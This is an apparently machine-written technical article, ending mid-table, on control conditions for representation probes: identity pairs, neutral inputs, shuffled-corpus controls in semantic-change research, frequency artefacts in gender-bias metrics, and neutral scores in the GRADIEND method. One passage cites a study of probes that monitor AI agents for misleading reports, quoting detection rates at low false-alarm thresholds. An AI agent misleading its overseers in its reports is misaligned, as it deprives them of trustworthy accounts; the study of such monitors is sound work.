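# Control conditions for representation probes: identity pairs and neutral inputs

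## Why a probe needs inputs that should score zero

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. A representation probe is a small function that turns those numbers into a score for some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true or a noun is feminine. Researchers train the probe on examples whose answers they already know, without changing the model. Zero-expectation controls test whether a probe that tells these examples apart actually measures the property. They are inputs, or comparisons between inputs, for which a valid probe should return zero because there is nothing to measure, such as a sentence without the property or a sentence compared with itself.

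Researchers have long had trouble finding reference points for probe scores. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings (one fixed vector per word). Belinkov then gives the example of a probe that reaches a performance of 87.8, and asks whether that is high or low and what it should be compared with.

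### What a probe computes

As a network processes a text, each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or a piece of one). In Llama-2-7B, an activation has 4,096 entries. Some probes read gradients instead. In training, the loss is a number that is large when the model gives the target word a low probability. The gradient is the vector that describes how the loss would change with each of the model's parameters, so it depends on the target word as well as the text. A researcher can therefore hide the article in a German sentence and compute one gradient for the word that belongs there (the factual target) and another for a different word (the alternative target).

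Most probes are linear. For an activation or gradient x, the score is

s = w·x + b

The probe computes a score by multiplying every entry of x by a weight, adding up the products, and adding a constant. The weight vector w is the learned direction. The score grows as x moves along w and stays the same when x moves at right angles to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the same form with an outer function that can convert the score into probabilities. Some researchers find w by minimising the prediction error on labelled examples. Others subtract the average activation of one class from that of the other.

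The constant b decides where zero lies. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) note in *Pretty Linear Liars* that, for probes fitted by least squares, the best b gives the average training input a score equal to the average training label. With two equally large classes labelled +1 and −1, that average label is 0, so zero is the midpoint between the classes. The fit does not require texts without the property to score zero.

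### Two classes leave the direction open

A probe can separate its two training classes perfectly without tracking the intended property, because the classes usually also differ in length, topic, source or vocabulary. Differences that affect the score but are unrelated to the property are called nuisance variation. Barez and colleagues mention word frequency, which correlates with part of speech, so a probe for nouns and verbs may partly detect whether a word is rare or common. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), words such as "choice", "would" and "say" marked the positive class, and "write" and "message" marked the negative one, so any direction that tracked the format or source of the prompts would have separated the two.

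In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how much of a probe's success can come from such differences, using ResNet50, an image network, and 148 concepts such as dogs, cars and buildings. For each concept, they trained an ordinary probe and collected pictures without the concept that the probe had wrongly flagged. Then they trained a second probe with those false alarms as its positive examples, so its training data contained no examples of the concept. On real examples of the concept, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for chance. The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

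A probe can predict well even if the model doesn't use the direction it finds. Emneby and colleagues fitted probes to 8,000 activations from Llama-2-7B to predict the birth years of named people. They tested each direction by copying the component along it from one person's activation into another's and checking whether the model's predicted birth decade changed to match. The plain least-squares probe had a prediction error of 0.067, compared with 0.251 for a probe with a penalty on large weights, tuned so that the copying worked as well as possible. But copying along the plain probe's direction left the predicted decade as far off as no copying at all (an error of 13.7), while copying along the penalised probe's direction reduced that error to 7.1.

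Their explanation fits in one formula. Along a direction in which the activations have variance σ², the fitted weight is

weight = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is that direction's covariance with the label, n the number of examples and λ the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, a direction in which activations hardly vary can get a huge weight from a tiny, accidental covariance. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, find the opposite leaning in probes that behave like maximum-margin classifiers, which look for the widest gap between two classes: these favour the directions in which activations vary most, and can pick up spurious features that way. So stray weight may sit in quiet directions or in loud ones, depending on how the researcher fitted the probe. It seems safer to measure it than to guess.

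A second gap in a two-class test is that it doesn't show where other inputs fall. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) describes probes built from about 250 contrasting pairs per concept, in which the negative passage was supposed to lack the concept. For moral valence, the negatives turned out to be morally bad rather than morally neutral. The pairs still separated cleanly and the direction was stable, but it ran from bad to good rather than from "no moral content" to "moral content". Scores on the two classes cannot distinguish these axes, but a third set of passages with no moral content could, because it should fall in the middle of a bad-to-good axis and at the bottom of a presence axis. Below, "zero" means the score an input without the property should receive, which on a presence axis may be the score of the negative class.

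### A worked example

Suppose each input has two numbers, a feature value (the property the probe is meant to measure) and a nuisance value. Every class A input is (1, 1), and every class B input is (−1, −1). With b = 0, any weight vector whose entries add up to 1 scores class A at +1 and class B at −1, so all such vectors fit the training data equally well.

The shortest vector that scores both classes perfectly is w = (0.5, 0.5), which still puts half its weight on the nuisance. It is also the maximum-margin solution. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that logistic regression, fitted by stochastic gradient descent without a penalty, tends towards the maximum-margin direction when the classes are separable. Subtracting one class average from the other gives the same direction.

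Neutral inputs have a feature value of 0. With these inputs added, the table compares the learned direction with two other probes, one that reads only the feature and one that reads only the nuisance.

| Input | w = (1, 0), feature only | w = (0.5, 0.5), learned | w = (0, 1), nuisance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 1) | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Class B: (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Neutral, nuisance always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
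| Neutral, nuisance with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | mean 0, standard deviation 0 | mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 | mean 0, standard deviation 1 |

Only the last row distinguishes the three probes, and only through its standard deviations. The means are zero everywhere, even for a probe that ignores the property completely, so a researcher who reports only the mean can't show whether a probe is good or useless. For a neutral input, the learned score is 0.5 times the nuisance value, so the spread of the neutral scores shows how much weight the nuisance received. If the nuisance never varies across the neutral set, as in the third row, the spread won't reveal the fault either.

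If the nuisance follows a normal distribution, about 16% of neutral inputs score above 0.5, closer to class A than to zero, and about 2.3% score at least as high as class A. These high scores matter a lot for a monitor that watches many harmless inputs and should rarely raise an alarm. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect misleading reports by AI agents. One probe had an AUROC of 0.979, meaning that a random positive case outscored a random negative one 97.9% of the time. But it caught 56.8% of the positive cases when the threshold was set so that 2% of neutral turns triggered a false alarm, and 18.9% when the false alarm rate was set to 1%.

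Spread can also turn into a shifted mean further down the line. Zhang and colleagues score every token of an agent's text and take the highest token score as the score of the whole run, which is a natural choice when a single lie is enough. But suppose the neutral tokens score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, as in the example. The highest of 100 independent neutral tokens then averages about 1.25, above anything in class A. (Neighbouring tokens are far from independent, so the real effect would be smaller.)

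### Identity pairs and neutral inputs

The terms "identity pair" and "neutral input" come from *Understanding or Memorizing?* (Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold, 2026), which studies German articles using GRADIEND, a method that compresses a model's gradient to a single number. A target pair makes the change that the probe should detect, such as replacing "der" with "die". An identity pair has the same form, but the original and the replacement are the same word. The neutral inputs are sentences from a German news corpus that contain no articles, other determiners or third-person pronouns.

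An identity pair has the same text on both sides, so topic, length, vocabulary and source all match, and any non-zero score must come from how the probe handles a single input. A neutral input lacks the property the probe is meant to measure but otherwise varies as ordinary text does. Neutral inputs are therefore better for detecting whether the probe puts weight on a nuisance feature, but they are harder to build, because somebody has to decide what counts as lacking the property and then filter for it.

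An identity pair is an informative control only if the probe's input does not cancel to zero. If a linear probe reads the difference between two activations, an identity pair gives it x − x = 0, so the score is the constant b for any direction w. A score of zero then checks only the constant and the software. The input does not cancel in the German study because the encoder reads only the gradient for the alternative target, which is generally not zero even when the alternative is the same word as the original. The method learns to reconstruct the difference between the two gradients, which is zero for an identity pair.

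A paraphrase pair is a looser version of the identity pair that changes the wording but keeps the property the same. *CG-Probes* (2026), which studies probes for queries written by patients, compares paraphrases with real changes for two graded properties. For one property, changing only the grade moved the score 3.7 times as much as paraphrasing the query at the same grade. For the other, it moved the score 6.2 times as much. Paraphrases should not have moved the score at all, but they moved it about 27% and 16% as much as a real change did. That is a respectable result, but an identity pair would have shown none of this movement because its wording never changes.

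### Three ways to miss zero

A shifted mean is the easiest fault to see. In the worked example, if all the neutral texts come from the same source as class A, their nuisance values average 1 instead of 0, and their scores average 0.5. A badly chosen constant b similarly shifts the score of every input. A simple fix is to subtract the typical neutral score from every score. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a study of 2,000 deception probes, uses the Alpaca dataset as its control and subtracts each probe's median Alpaca score before reporting that probe's scores.

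Subtraction moves every score by the same amount, so it doesn't reduce excess spread, and a standard deviation of 0.5 remains 0.5. To reduce the spread, a researcher has to change the direction, for example by adding training examples in which the feature and the nuisance disagree. In the worked example, adding an input such as (1, −1) labelled +1 would determine the direction, since only w = (1, 0) fits it along with the other two classes.

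The third fault is a shift confined to one subgroup, which may not show up in either the overall mean or the standard deviation. Suppose the nuisance value is +1 for half the neutral inputs, say news text, and −1 for the other half, say forum posts. The learned direction scores the halves at +0.5 and −0.5. The overall mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the same as for the normally distributed nuisance in the table, although here the source of the text accounts for all of the spread. *Negative controls*, a paper on the caveats of such controls in epidemiology, notes that biases in opposite directions can similarly combine to produce a near-null result. Splitting the neutral scores by available labels (source, length, the word under study) before averaging can reveal these shifts, but only in subgroups that have been labelled.

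### Controls in training and controls held out

Drechsel and colleagues included identity pairs in the training data as a "do-not-change" constraint, so fitting penalised any update the method produced for them. They kept their other control, the neutral sentences, out of training and used it as a check afterwards.

A zero score is stronger evidence on a held-out control than on a control the probe was trained to score at zero, because the held-out result was not a training target. On a trained control, a zero shows that the training worked and, if the test sentences are new, that the constraint generalizes to unseen sentences of that kind. It is little evidence about other kinds of text. A non-zero score on a trained control needs an explanation, because it remains despite training to remove it. On a held-out control, it may only mean that the text is unlike the training data.

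A control can also lose its independence without entering the training data. Once a researcher has subtracted the median score on a neutral dataset, that dataset's median is zero by construction, so the check requires a new neutral dataset. Random-label controls, which refit a probe on shuffled labels, instead test how well the fitting procedure can fit meaningless labels.

### The same idea in laboratories and online experiments

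Experimenters in other fields have used conditions with an expected result of zero for much longer. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) defines a null control as a condition whose outcome, or effect, researchers assume in advance to be zero. Its running example is a trial of coffee and blood pressure with an extra group that drinks nothing and sits quietly. If live election results on the waiting room television raised participants' blood pressure, the rise would appear even in the group that drank nothing.

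The stress adds variance but leaves the estimated effect of caffeine unbiased if people are assigned to rooms independently of what they drink, whereas the estimate is biased if the caffeine drinkers tend to end up near the television. The nuisance in the worked example has both effects. It correlates with the class in the training data, which distorts the direction, and it varies freely among the neutral inputs, which spreads out their scores.

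*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), a guidance paper for epidemiologists, gives a widely used definition of a negative control with two conditions. The control variable must have no causal link to the exposure or outcome, and it must share the sources of bias that threaten the main comparison. A neutral set without nuisance variation meets the first condition but fails the second, which is why it scored exactly zero in the table and why that score is uninformative.

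The closest parallel to the identity pair comes from online experiments. Companies compare two versions of a product by showing each to a different random group of users. In an A/A test, both groups get the same version, so the true effect is zero. The measured difference is not exactly zero, because the groups contain different people, but in theory the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about 5% below 0.05. Microsoft's *p-Values for Your p-Values* describes checks of this kind on the metrics of about a dozen products. In a typical product, 10–15% of the metrics failed. One metric failed because its p-values from 200 simulated A/A tests were all close to 0.32 instead of evenly spread. A logging error had given a single user more than a million clicks, which dominated the results of whichever group that user was in. A check that only counted p-values below 0.05 would have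 missed this error, because there were none.

Jeunen (2025), in *t-Testing the Waters*, automated the check with 5,000 resampled A/A comparisons for each of 50 types of user event, using data from about 2 million users. Most events behaved as the theory predicts, but several did not. Rare events failed more often, but rarity alone did not predict which events would fail, so each one had to be tested.

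Unlike A/A tests, probes have no theorem that gives the expected distribution of scores on neutral inputs, so the researcher has to estimate it from the neutral inputs themselves. Bots and colleagues describe a procedure for this from epidemiology, in which researchers fit a normal curve to the estimates from many negative controls (37 and 67 in the two original applications) and then judge the result of interest against the curve's mean and spread instead of against zero. They also advise researchers to decide beforehand what will count as a null result. In the worked example, the perfect score of +1 for class A is two standard deviations from the mean of the neutral inputs' scores.

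## Shuffled text: measuring change where there is none

In the 2010s, researchers began using word embeddings to measure how word meanings drift over decades, and some proposed general laws of drift. In *Outta Control*, Dubossarsky, Weinshall and Grossman (2017) tested three of these laws on text in which no drift was possible and found most of each effect there too. Their study is an early and unusually clear example of a zero-expectation control on learned representations.

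An embedding method gives each word a vector based on the words that appear near it, so words with similar contexts get similar vectors. To measure change, researchers train a separate set of vectors on each decade's text and compare a word's vector in one decade with its vector in the next. The usual measure is the cosine distance:

cosDist(x, y) = 1 − (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The distance is 0 when the two vectors point the same way, and it grows as the angle between them widens.

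*Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky, 2016) proposed two of the laws. The law of conformity is that frequent words change more slowly, and the law of innovation is that words with many meanings change faster. The third law, which Dubossarsky proposed with other colleagues in 2015, is that words typical of their category change less (a robin is a more typical bird than a parrot).

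### Shuffling the decades

The researchers took five-word snippets of English fiction from Google Books, 10 million for each year from 1900 to 1999, and grouped them by decade. For the control, they moved the snippets between decades at random, then trained new vectors on each shuffled decade and repeated the measurements. The snippets stayed whole, so words kept their neighbours, and the amount of text per decade stayed the same. But if a word's use had changed during the century, its old and new uses were now spread evenly across the decades, so there was no historical change left to find.

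A second control used text from 1999 only. The researchers drew 30 random samples of 10 million snippets from that year and measured the distances between each word's vectors across the samples. Each comparison is close to an identity pair because it uses the same word from the same year, but the two vectors come from different samples of text.

The shuffled decades passed three checks. Their change scores were lower than the genuine ones, less variable, and roughly equal from decade to decade. All of these scores were also significantly above zero.

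The correlation between a word's frequency and its change score was −0.748 in the genuine decades and −0.747 in the shuffled ones. The table shows how much of the variance in change scores the researchers' regressions explained for two kinds of vector. PPMI vectors record how much more often two words occur together than their separate frequencies predict. The compressed vectors are PPMI vectors reduced to 300 entries by singular value decomposition.

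| Predictors of change | Compressed, genuine | Compressed, shuffled | PPMI, genuine | PPMI, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 67% | 56% | 8% | 0% |
| Frequency and number of meanings | 68% | 60% | 9% | 4% |
| Frequency and typicality | 65% | 60% | 2% | 0% |

(The last row comes from a different regression model, so it is better to compare along the rows than down the columns.)

With compressed vectors, shuffling removed only 5 to 11 percentage points of explained variance. The samples from 1999 help explain why. In those samples, the correlation between frequency and apparent change was −0.915 for raw co-occurrence counts and −0.295 for PPMI vectors, but compression strengthened it again to −0.793 by distorting the vectors of rare words more than those of common ones.

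Dubossarsky and colleagues concluded that frequency probably affects the rate of change, but only slightly. The PPMI columns are the best evidence for this, because in them frequency explains nothing in the shuffled text but 8% in the genuine text. They found that the number of meanings makes no independent contribution, because it is so closely tied to frequency.

### Why unchanged words seem to move

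A word's vector is an estimate from a limited sample of text, so two samples give two slightly different vectors even if the meaning is the same. Suppose x and y are independent estimates of this kind, with the same distribution and both scaled to length 1. Then ‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2(x · y), which is twice the cosine distance. The expected value of ‖x − y‖² is also twice the sum of the variances of the vector's entries. Therefore

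E[cosDist(x, y)] = Σ Var(xᵢ)

The expected distance between two vectors for an unchanged word is the total sampling variance. It is zero only if there is no noise, because squared errors can't cancel.

The noise also depends on word frequency. If a word occurs n times and a fraction p of its neighbours are some other word, the estimate of p has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. A word that occurs 100 times as often therefore has a hundredth of the variance. Dubossarsky and colleagues proved that for count vectors the expected distance falls as n grows and, under certain conditions, rises with the number of meanings. So rare words and ambiguous words seem to change faster even when nothing changes, which is what the laws of conformity and innovation predict. Word frequency is a particularly awkward nuisance variable because it differs enormously between words.

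A signed score, such as a linear probe's, can average to zero despite noise. A distance cannot be negative, so noise raises its mean. A mean distance above zero is therefore normal on a no-change control, and it is more useful to compare the genuine value with the control value than with zero.

Another option is to estimate the noise and subtract it. Green, Hobbs and colleagues (2025) show in *Measuring Distances in High Dimensional Spaces* that the expected squared distance between two estimated vectors is the true squared distance plus the variances of the differences between their entries. Subtracting good estimates of those variances gives a quantity that can be negative and averages to zero when the true distance is zero. The correction is exact only for squared Euclidean distance, but it also removes much of the bias from cosine similarity.

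Collecting more text doesn't always correct for unequal group sizes. Green and colleagues randomly divided tweets containing the word "children" into groups, so the true difference was zero, and compared even splits with 90–10 splits. The distances shrank as the sample grew from 200 to 10,000 tweets, but the 90–10 distance stayed larger by about the same factor. The noise in a difference between two group averages is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. For n tweets, this is 4/n with an even split and about 11.1/n with a 90–10 split. The bias is therefore about 2.8 times as large for the 90–10 split at any sample size, and a researcher could easily mistake it for a bigger difference in how the groups use the word.

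### A signed score that still misses zero

Signed scores can have a systematic error that doesn't cancel. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, studied a common measure of gender bias in text:

bias(x) = mean cos(x, female words) − mean cos(x, male words)

The female list has eight words, such as "she" and "daughter", and the male list has their counterparts. A positive score means that word x lies closer to the female words, and a negative score means it lies closer to the male words. The researchers trained two embedding methods, skip-gram and GloVe, on the English Wikipedia and scored about 222,000 words. Frequent words tended to score as male with both methods, and rare words also tended to score as female with GloVe.

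This could have been a real property of Wikipedia, if common words appear in more male contexts there. To find out, the researchers made five copies of the corpus with every word moved to a random position, trained new vectors on each copy, and averaged each word's five scores. Shuffling kept each word's frequency but removed its context, so no word had any real association with either gender.

On the shuffled text, where the correct score is zero, male bias still grew with frequency under both methods. For words with more than about 10,000 occurrences, the average shift was large relative to the spread of scores. Rare words still leaned female in GloVe but leaned slightly male in skip-gram. Because GloVe's errors for rare and common words had opposite signs, an average over the whole vocabulary could have hidden much of the problem. The researchers also tested a metric without embeddings,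 which compares how often a word occurs near female words and near male words. It showed a small male skew at all frequencies but no clear dependence on frequency.

Valentini and colleagues suggest that the metrics pick up the different frequencies of the gendered words. In their corpus, "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times, and shuffling does not change these counts. A companion paper, *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022), supports this explanation. It reports that in shuffled text, frequent words have vectors similar to those of other frequent words. The similarity depended on frequency in all 78 training configurations tested, across skip-gram, GloVe and FastText.

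They then deleted randomly chosen sentences containing "he" from the original Wikipedia until the word occurred only 10,000 times. The remaining sentences used "he" in the same ways as before, but the scores changed considerably. In GloVe, "war" and "battle" could score as more female than "hostess". The researchers suggest choosing male and female words of similar frequency, or duplicating documents until the frequencies match.

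### What else shuffling destroys

Shuffling a corpus removes every effect that depends on the original arrangement of the text, including effects other than the one under study. Moving snippets between decades mixes genres as well as meanings. *Contextualized language models for semantic change detection* (2022) gives the example of "mg", which had a high change score in the 1990s because the corpus for that decade included recipes with the phrase "mg cholesterol", although the word still meant milligram. Shuffling would spread the recipes across all decades and remove this effect, so a score that drops after shuffling may have measured a change of genre.

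Shuffling also changes the noise it is supposed to measure. In *A Wind of Change*, Schlechtweg, Hätty and colleagues (2019) applied the control to two sets of 22 German words that people had ranked by how much their meanings differed between two corpora. For the historical set, the corpora were texts from 1750–1799 and 1850–1899; for the cookery set, they were general German and cookery texts. After shuffling, the average predicted change fell only from 0.50 to 0.36 in the historical set and from 0.53 to 0.44 in the cookery set. For one of the best models, the correlation with the human ranking fell from 0.816 to 0.180 in the historical set but only from 0.767 to 0.763 in the cookery set.

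Frequency seems to be part of the reason, since the cookery correlation fell to 0.576 when the researchers also cut every word to about 50 uses per corpus. They suggest that shuffling also makes the vectors noisier by mixing a word's meanings. The German word "Form", for example, usually means "shape" but means "baking tin" in cookery, so each corpus mostly contains one meaning before shuffling and both contain a mixture afterwards. If shuffling does add this noise, the shuffled distance is too high a baseline for the words that differ most, and subtracting it would understate their change.

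### Later versions of the control

*Time-Out* (Dubossarsky, Hengchen and colleagues, 2019) uses the shuffle to compare methods. It subtracts the average distance in shuffled text from the average in genuine text and treats the remainder as true change. The remainder was 0.033 for skip-gram vectors trained separately on each decade and then rotated into alignment, and 0.059 when all the decades were trained together in one space, with a separate vector for each target word in each decade. The paper attributes much of the difference to alignment noise.

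The same paper contains a control very like an identity pair. To simulate a new meaning, the researchers gradually added the contexts of a "donor" word to those of a "recipient" word. For each control word, the donor and recipient were the same, so its frequency doubled but its meaning didn't change. They classified a word as changed if the largest of its six change scores fell in one of the middle four positions. The aligned method correctly classified 37% of the control words as stable, barely above the 33% expected by chance, while the shared space method reached 57%. On words that had gained an unrelated meaning, the two methods scored 86% and 91%, so the controls revealed a weakness that was much less visible in the results for changed words.

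Other researchers have applied the shuffle to one word at a time. *Tracing the Development of the Virtual Particle Concept Using Semantic Change Detection* (2024) uses a model that gives every occurrence of a word its own vector. The study repeatedly reassigns the vectors for "virtual" at random between two periods and recalculates the change score, which gives a baseline at that word's own frequency. Against this baseline, the shifts in the dominant meaning of "virtual" were significant for almost all intervals. The general laws remain unsettled, and *Beyond frequency measures* (2026) still calls the link between frequency and meaning change "a debated null hypothesis".

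Similarity scores have a floor for much the same reason as distances. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) examined the claim that neural networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow. They show that several popular measures give positive similarity even for unrelated representations, and that this baseline rises with the length of the vectors. Their control randomly re-pairs the inputs of the two models, so that one model's vector for an input is compared with the other model's vector for a different input. If the researcher reports the best match over all pairs of layers, the control does too. After this correction, the trend towards greater similarity largely disappeared for measures of overall structure, but the models' representations still had significant similarity in which inputs were close neighbours.

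An effect that reappears in shuffled text may have a different cause there. In *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry*, Quigley (2026) trained skip-gram on part of Wikipedia and on shuffled copies, then compared each set of vectors with random points of the same mean and covariance. One statistic, local dimension, estimates how many independent directions a word's nearest neighbours spread in. It was 34 below the random baseline for the original text and about 5 below it for the shuffled text, so most of the original text's gap depended on context.

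A second statistic measures how much neighbouring words share the same neighbours. The shuffled models reproduced 91% of the original excess over the baseline, but they did so through a few hub words that were close to very many others. The most connected word had about 900 links in the shuffled models, compared with 74 in the original. Quigley therefore leaves the source of the original excess undetermined. The matching correlations of −0.748 and −0.747 alone would leave the same doubt, but the 1999 samples and the proofs show how frequency can produce such a correlation without any change in meaning.

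## Neutral words in a probe for gender, race and religion

Researchers who probe a finished language model can use inputs that lack the probed property as a control. This leaves the text intact, whereas shuffling a corpus to remove the property also scrambles everything else in it. *GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025) uses two sets of neutral inputs for probes of gender, race and religion. Each probe was trained only on two opposing classes, such as female and male, so the training did not determine how neutral inputs would score. Their scores were still close to zero in some models but varied widely in others.

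### From a hidden word to a single number

In the sentence "Alice explained the vision as best she could", the researchers hide "she", the factual target, and use "he" as the alternative target. Only the target differs between the two gradients, so subtracting the alternative gradient from the factual one removes what they share and leaves what separates the pronouns.

GRADIEND learns to predict this difference from the factual gradient g alone, and the prediction has to pass through a single number h:

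h = tanh(W_e · g + b_e)

predicted difference = h · W_d + b_d

The first line is the encoder. It is a linear probe followed by tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The second line is the decoder, which turns h back into a vector with one entry per model parameter. W_e, W_d and b_d are vectors of that length, and b_e is a single number. Training adjusts all of them to minimise the mean squared error between the predicted and the actual difference. (In their later study of German articles, Drechsel and colleagues gave the encoder the alternative gradient instead.)

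The method separates the genders without receiving gender labels because the gradient difference changes sign between them. If D is the typical gradient for "she" minus the typical gradient for "he", a sentence about Alice has a difference near D and a sentence about Bob has one near −D. The decoder can only scale or flip one vector and add a constant, so it does best when W_d is close to D and h is near +1 for one gender and −1 for the other. Which gender gets the plus sign is arbitrary, so the researchers flip the scores where necessary to make female positive.

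They left the model's prediction head, the final layers that produce word probabilities, out of the gradient so that the decoded updates would change the language model itself and not just its output layer. This also makes the probe's task less trivial. The loss gradient at a word's output score is the word's predicted probability, minus 1 if the word is the target, so only the target has a negative value. A probe with access to the head's gradients could identify the target almost directly.

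A score of zero is the midpoint between two genders, but it still decodes to an update, because the decoder returns b_d at h = 0. In BERT-base, an encoder-only model, the best setting for reducing gender bias used h = 0. Adding a small multiple of b_d to the model's parameters narrowed the gap between the probabilities of male and female names from 12.5 to 7.0 percentage points in a set of test sentences.

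### Two ways to find a neutral input

The training sentences for gender come from BookCorpus, a collection of fiction. Each has at least 50 characters and exactly one first name, drawn from a list of 1,398 names with a clear gender and no other meaning, which excludes "April" and "Christian". The matching "he" or "she" must come after the name. A filter rejects sentences with the opposite pronoun, with words such as "his" or "herself", or with any of 2,421 gendered nouns. This left 83,772 sentences. Of these, 27,031 remained after a second filter, which kept a sentence only if a BERT model ranked the correct pronoun first for each of 50 female and 50 male names inserted into it.

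For the first neutral set, the researchers reused these sentences but left the name and pronoun visible and hid a random gender-neutral word instead. In the example above, they might hide "vision". The neutral inputs therefore have the same source, length, topic and names as the target inputs, and differ only in the hidden word, its position and its part of speech. This makes the set a good test of whether the probe responds to gender anywhere in the sentence or only to the gender of the hidden word.

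The other set, BIASNEUTRAL, contains about 20 million sentences from BookCorpus. The researchers removed every sentence that contained a gender-specific word, a word from their race and religion lists (such as "African"), or a name from a list of about 40,000. They also removed duplicates and sentences under 50 characters. The source and minimum length match the gender data, but the topics and sentence patterns can differ because every training sentence names a person and no BIASNEUTRAL sentence does.

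If BIASNEUTRAL scored near zero and the neutral words in the training sentences did not, the likely cause would be the names and pronouns still in the context. If the reverse were true, a researcher would look for a difference in topic or sentence type.

Neither set controls for how predictable the hidden word is. The training sentences were all ones where BERT's top prediction was correct, but the neutral words were not filtered this way. The gradient shrinks towards zero as the predicted probability of the target approaches one, so an easy neutral word can score near zero just because its gradient is small, while a hard one can score further from zero because its gradient is large. Grouping the neutral scores by the model's loss would separate these cases.

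The researchers used neither set to train the probes or to choose among them, so the neutral scores are held-out results. For each model, they trained three gender probes from different random starting points and kept the one that best separated the two genders on validation sentences.

### Reading the correlations

The main measure is the Pearson correlation between the scores and the labels, with female inputs labelled +1, male inputs −1 and neutral inputs 0. On gendered inputs alone, the correlation was 0.957 for BERT-base, 0.908 for BERT-large and 1.000 for GPT-2. With the neutral inputs included, it fell to 0.713 for BERT-base and 0.660 for BERT-large, but only to 0.984 for GPT-2.

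It is hard to tell from these numbers how far the neutral inputs lie from zero. Suppose the probe is perfect on gendered inputs, with every score at exactly +1 or −1 and equal numbers of each. Let q be the share of gendered inputs in the test data, and let the neutral scores have mean m and standard deviation s. The correlation is then

r = 1 / √(1 + s²(1 − q)/q + m²(1 − q))

| Neutral scores | r, half the inputs neutral | r, three quarters neutral |
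|---|---|---|
| All exactly 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| All at +1, like the female class | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Half at +1, half at −1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

A probe that scores every neutral sentence as fully female would still reach a correlation of 0.82 or 0.76, which is better than either BERT model. The correlation penalizes a shifted mean only lightly, and it can't distinguish a shift from a spread. It also depends on the mix of inputs. An early version of the experiment combined 5,406 gendered inputs with 15,406 neutral ones, so the right-hand column is probably more relevant.

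In that early version, the researchers report that the neutral scores centred on zero but were less precise than the gendered ones, which suggests that spread caused most of the drop in BERT. They also calculated each neutral set's average distance from zero, and an accuracy that counts scores between −0.5 and 0.5 as neutral. Both are easier to interpret than the correlation. In the slides for their conference talk, *GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026), they say that neutral inputs "remain distinct from the feature classes", which is a weaker claim than that they score zero.

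For the decoder-only models, GPT-2 and the two LLaMA models, the researchers cut the sentence off just before the hidden word and had the model predict the next word with its original output layer. This makes the neutral words in the training sentences an easier control, because if the hidden word comes before the name, the cut removes the name too, and the remaining context may not indicate gender at all. But reading direction can't fully explain the good results, because RoBERTa, which is encoder-only like BERT, also did well.

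### Why an untrained midpoint can land near zero

If a neutral gradient has almost no component along W_e, then W_e · g is close to zero and h is close to tanh(b_e), regardless of the gradient's other components.

Two considerations suggest that the component is small. First, BERT-base has roughly 100 million parameters, and two random directions in a space that large are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.0001. Real gradients are not random, since most text calls for some of the same adjustments to a model. But the gradients for "he" and "she" also share many of these adjustments, and the encoder has to give the two pronouns opposite signs. It can't do that if W_e responds strongly to the shared adjustments, unless b_e cancels the response.

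Only b_e remains, and training on two classes hardly constrains it. Suppose W_e · g is 4 for female inputs, −2 for male inputs and 0 for neutral ones. The table shows the scores for three values of b_e.

| b_e | Female | Male | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | −0.964 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.998 | −0.987 | −0.462 |
| −1 | 0.995 | −0.995 | −0.762 |

The gendered scores barely change because tanh is almost flat at both ends, but the neutral score moves three quarters of the way to the male class. The last row is also the most symmetrical for the two classes, so good training can produce a bad neutral point.

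In the gender experiments, the training settings seem to have prevented much of this. With the standard initialisation, b_e starts very close to zero, and the Adam optimiser moves each parameter by at most roughly the learning rate per step. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and 23,653 steps, b_e could move by at most about 0.24, so a gradient with no component along W_e would score between about −0.24 and 0.24. The LLaMA models had a learning rate ten times as high, which raises the limit to about 2.4, but their neutral scores were still good.

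If b_e is this small in BERT, most of the spread must come from neutral gradients that have a component along W_e. The shape of tanh then exaggerates the difference in spread between neutral and gendered inputs. Adding 0.5 before the tanh moves a neutral score from 0 to 0.46 but a female score only from 0.995 to 0.998. Tightly clustered scores for the two gendered classes are therefore no evidence that neutral scores will cluster tightly too.

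### Repeat runs and unseen words

The table shows the correlation, with neutral inputs included, for all three training runs of each gender probe. The last column is the average difference between two runs' scores for the same input.

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean difference between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.713 | 0.076 | 0.706 | 0.373 |
| BERT-large | 0.621 | 0.622 | 0.660 | 0.117 |
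| DistilBERT | 0.939 | 0.862 | 0.860 | 0.179 |
| RoBERTa | 0.964 | 0.977 | 0.953 | 0.024 |
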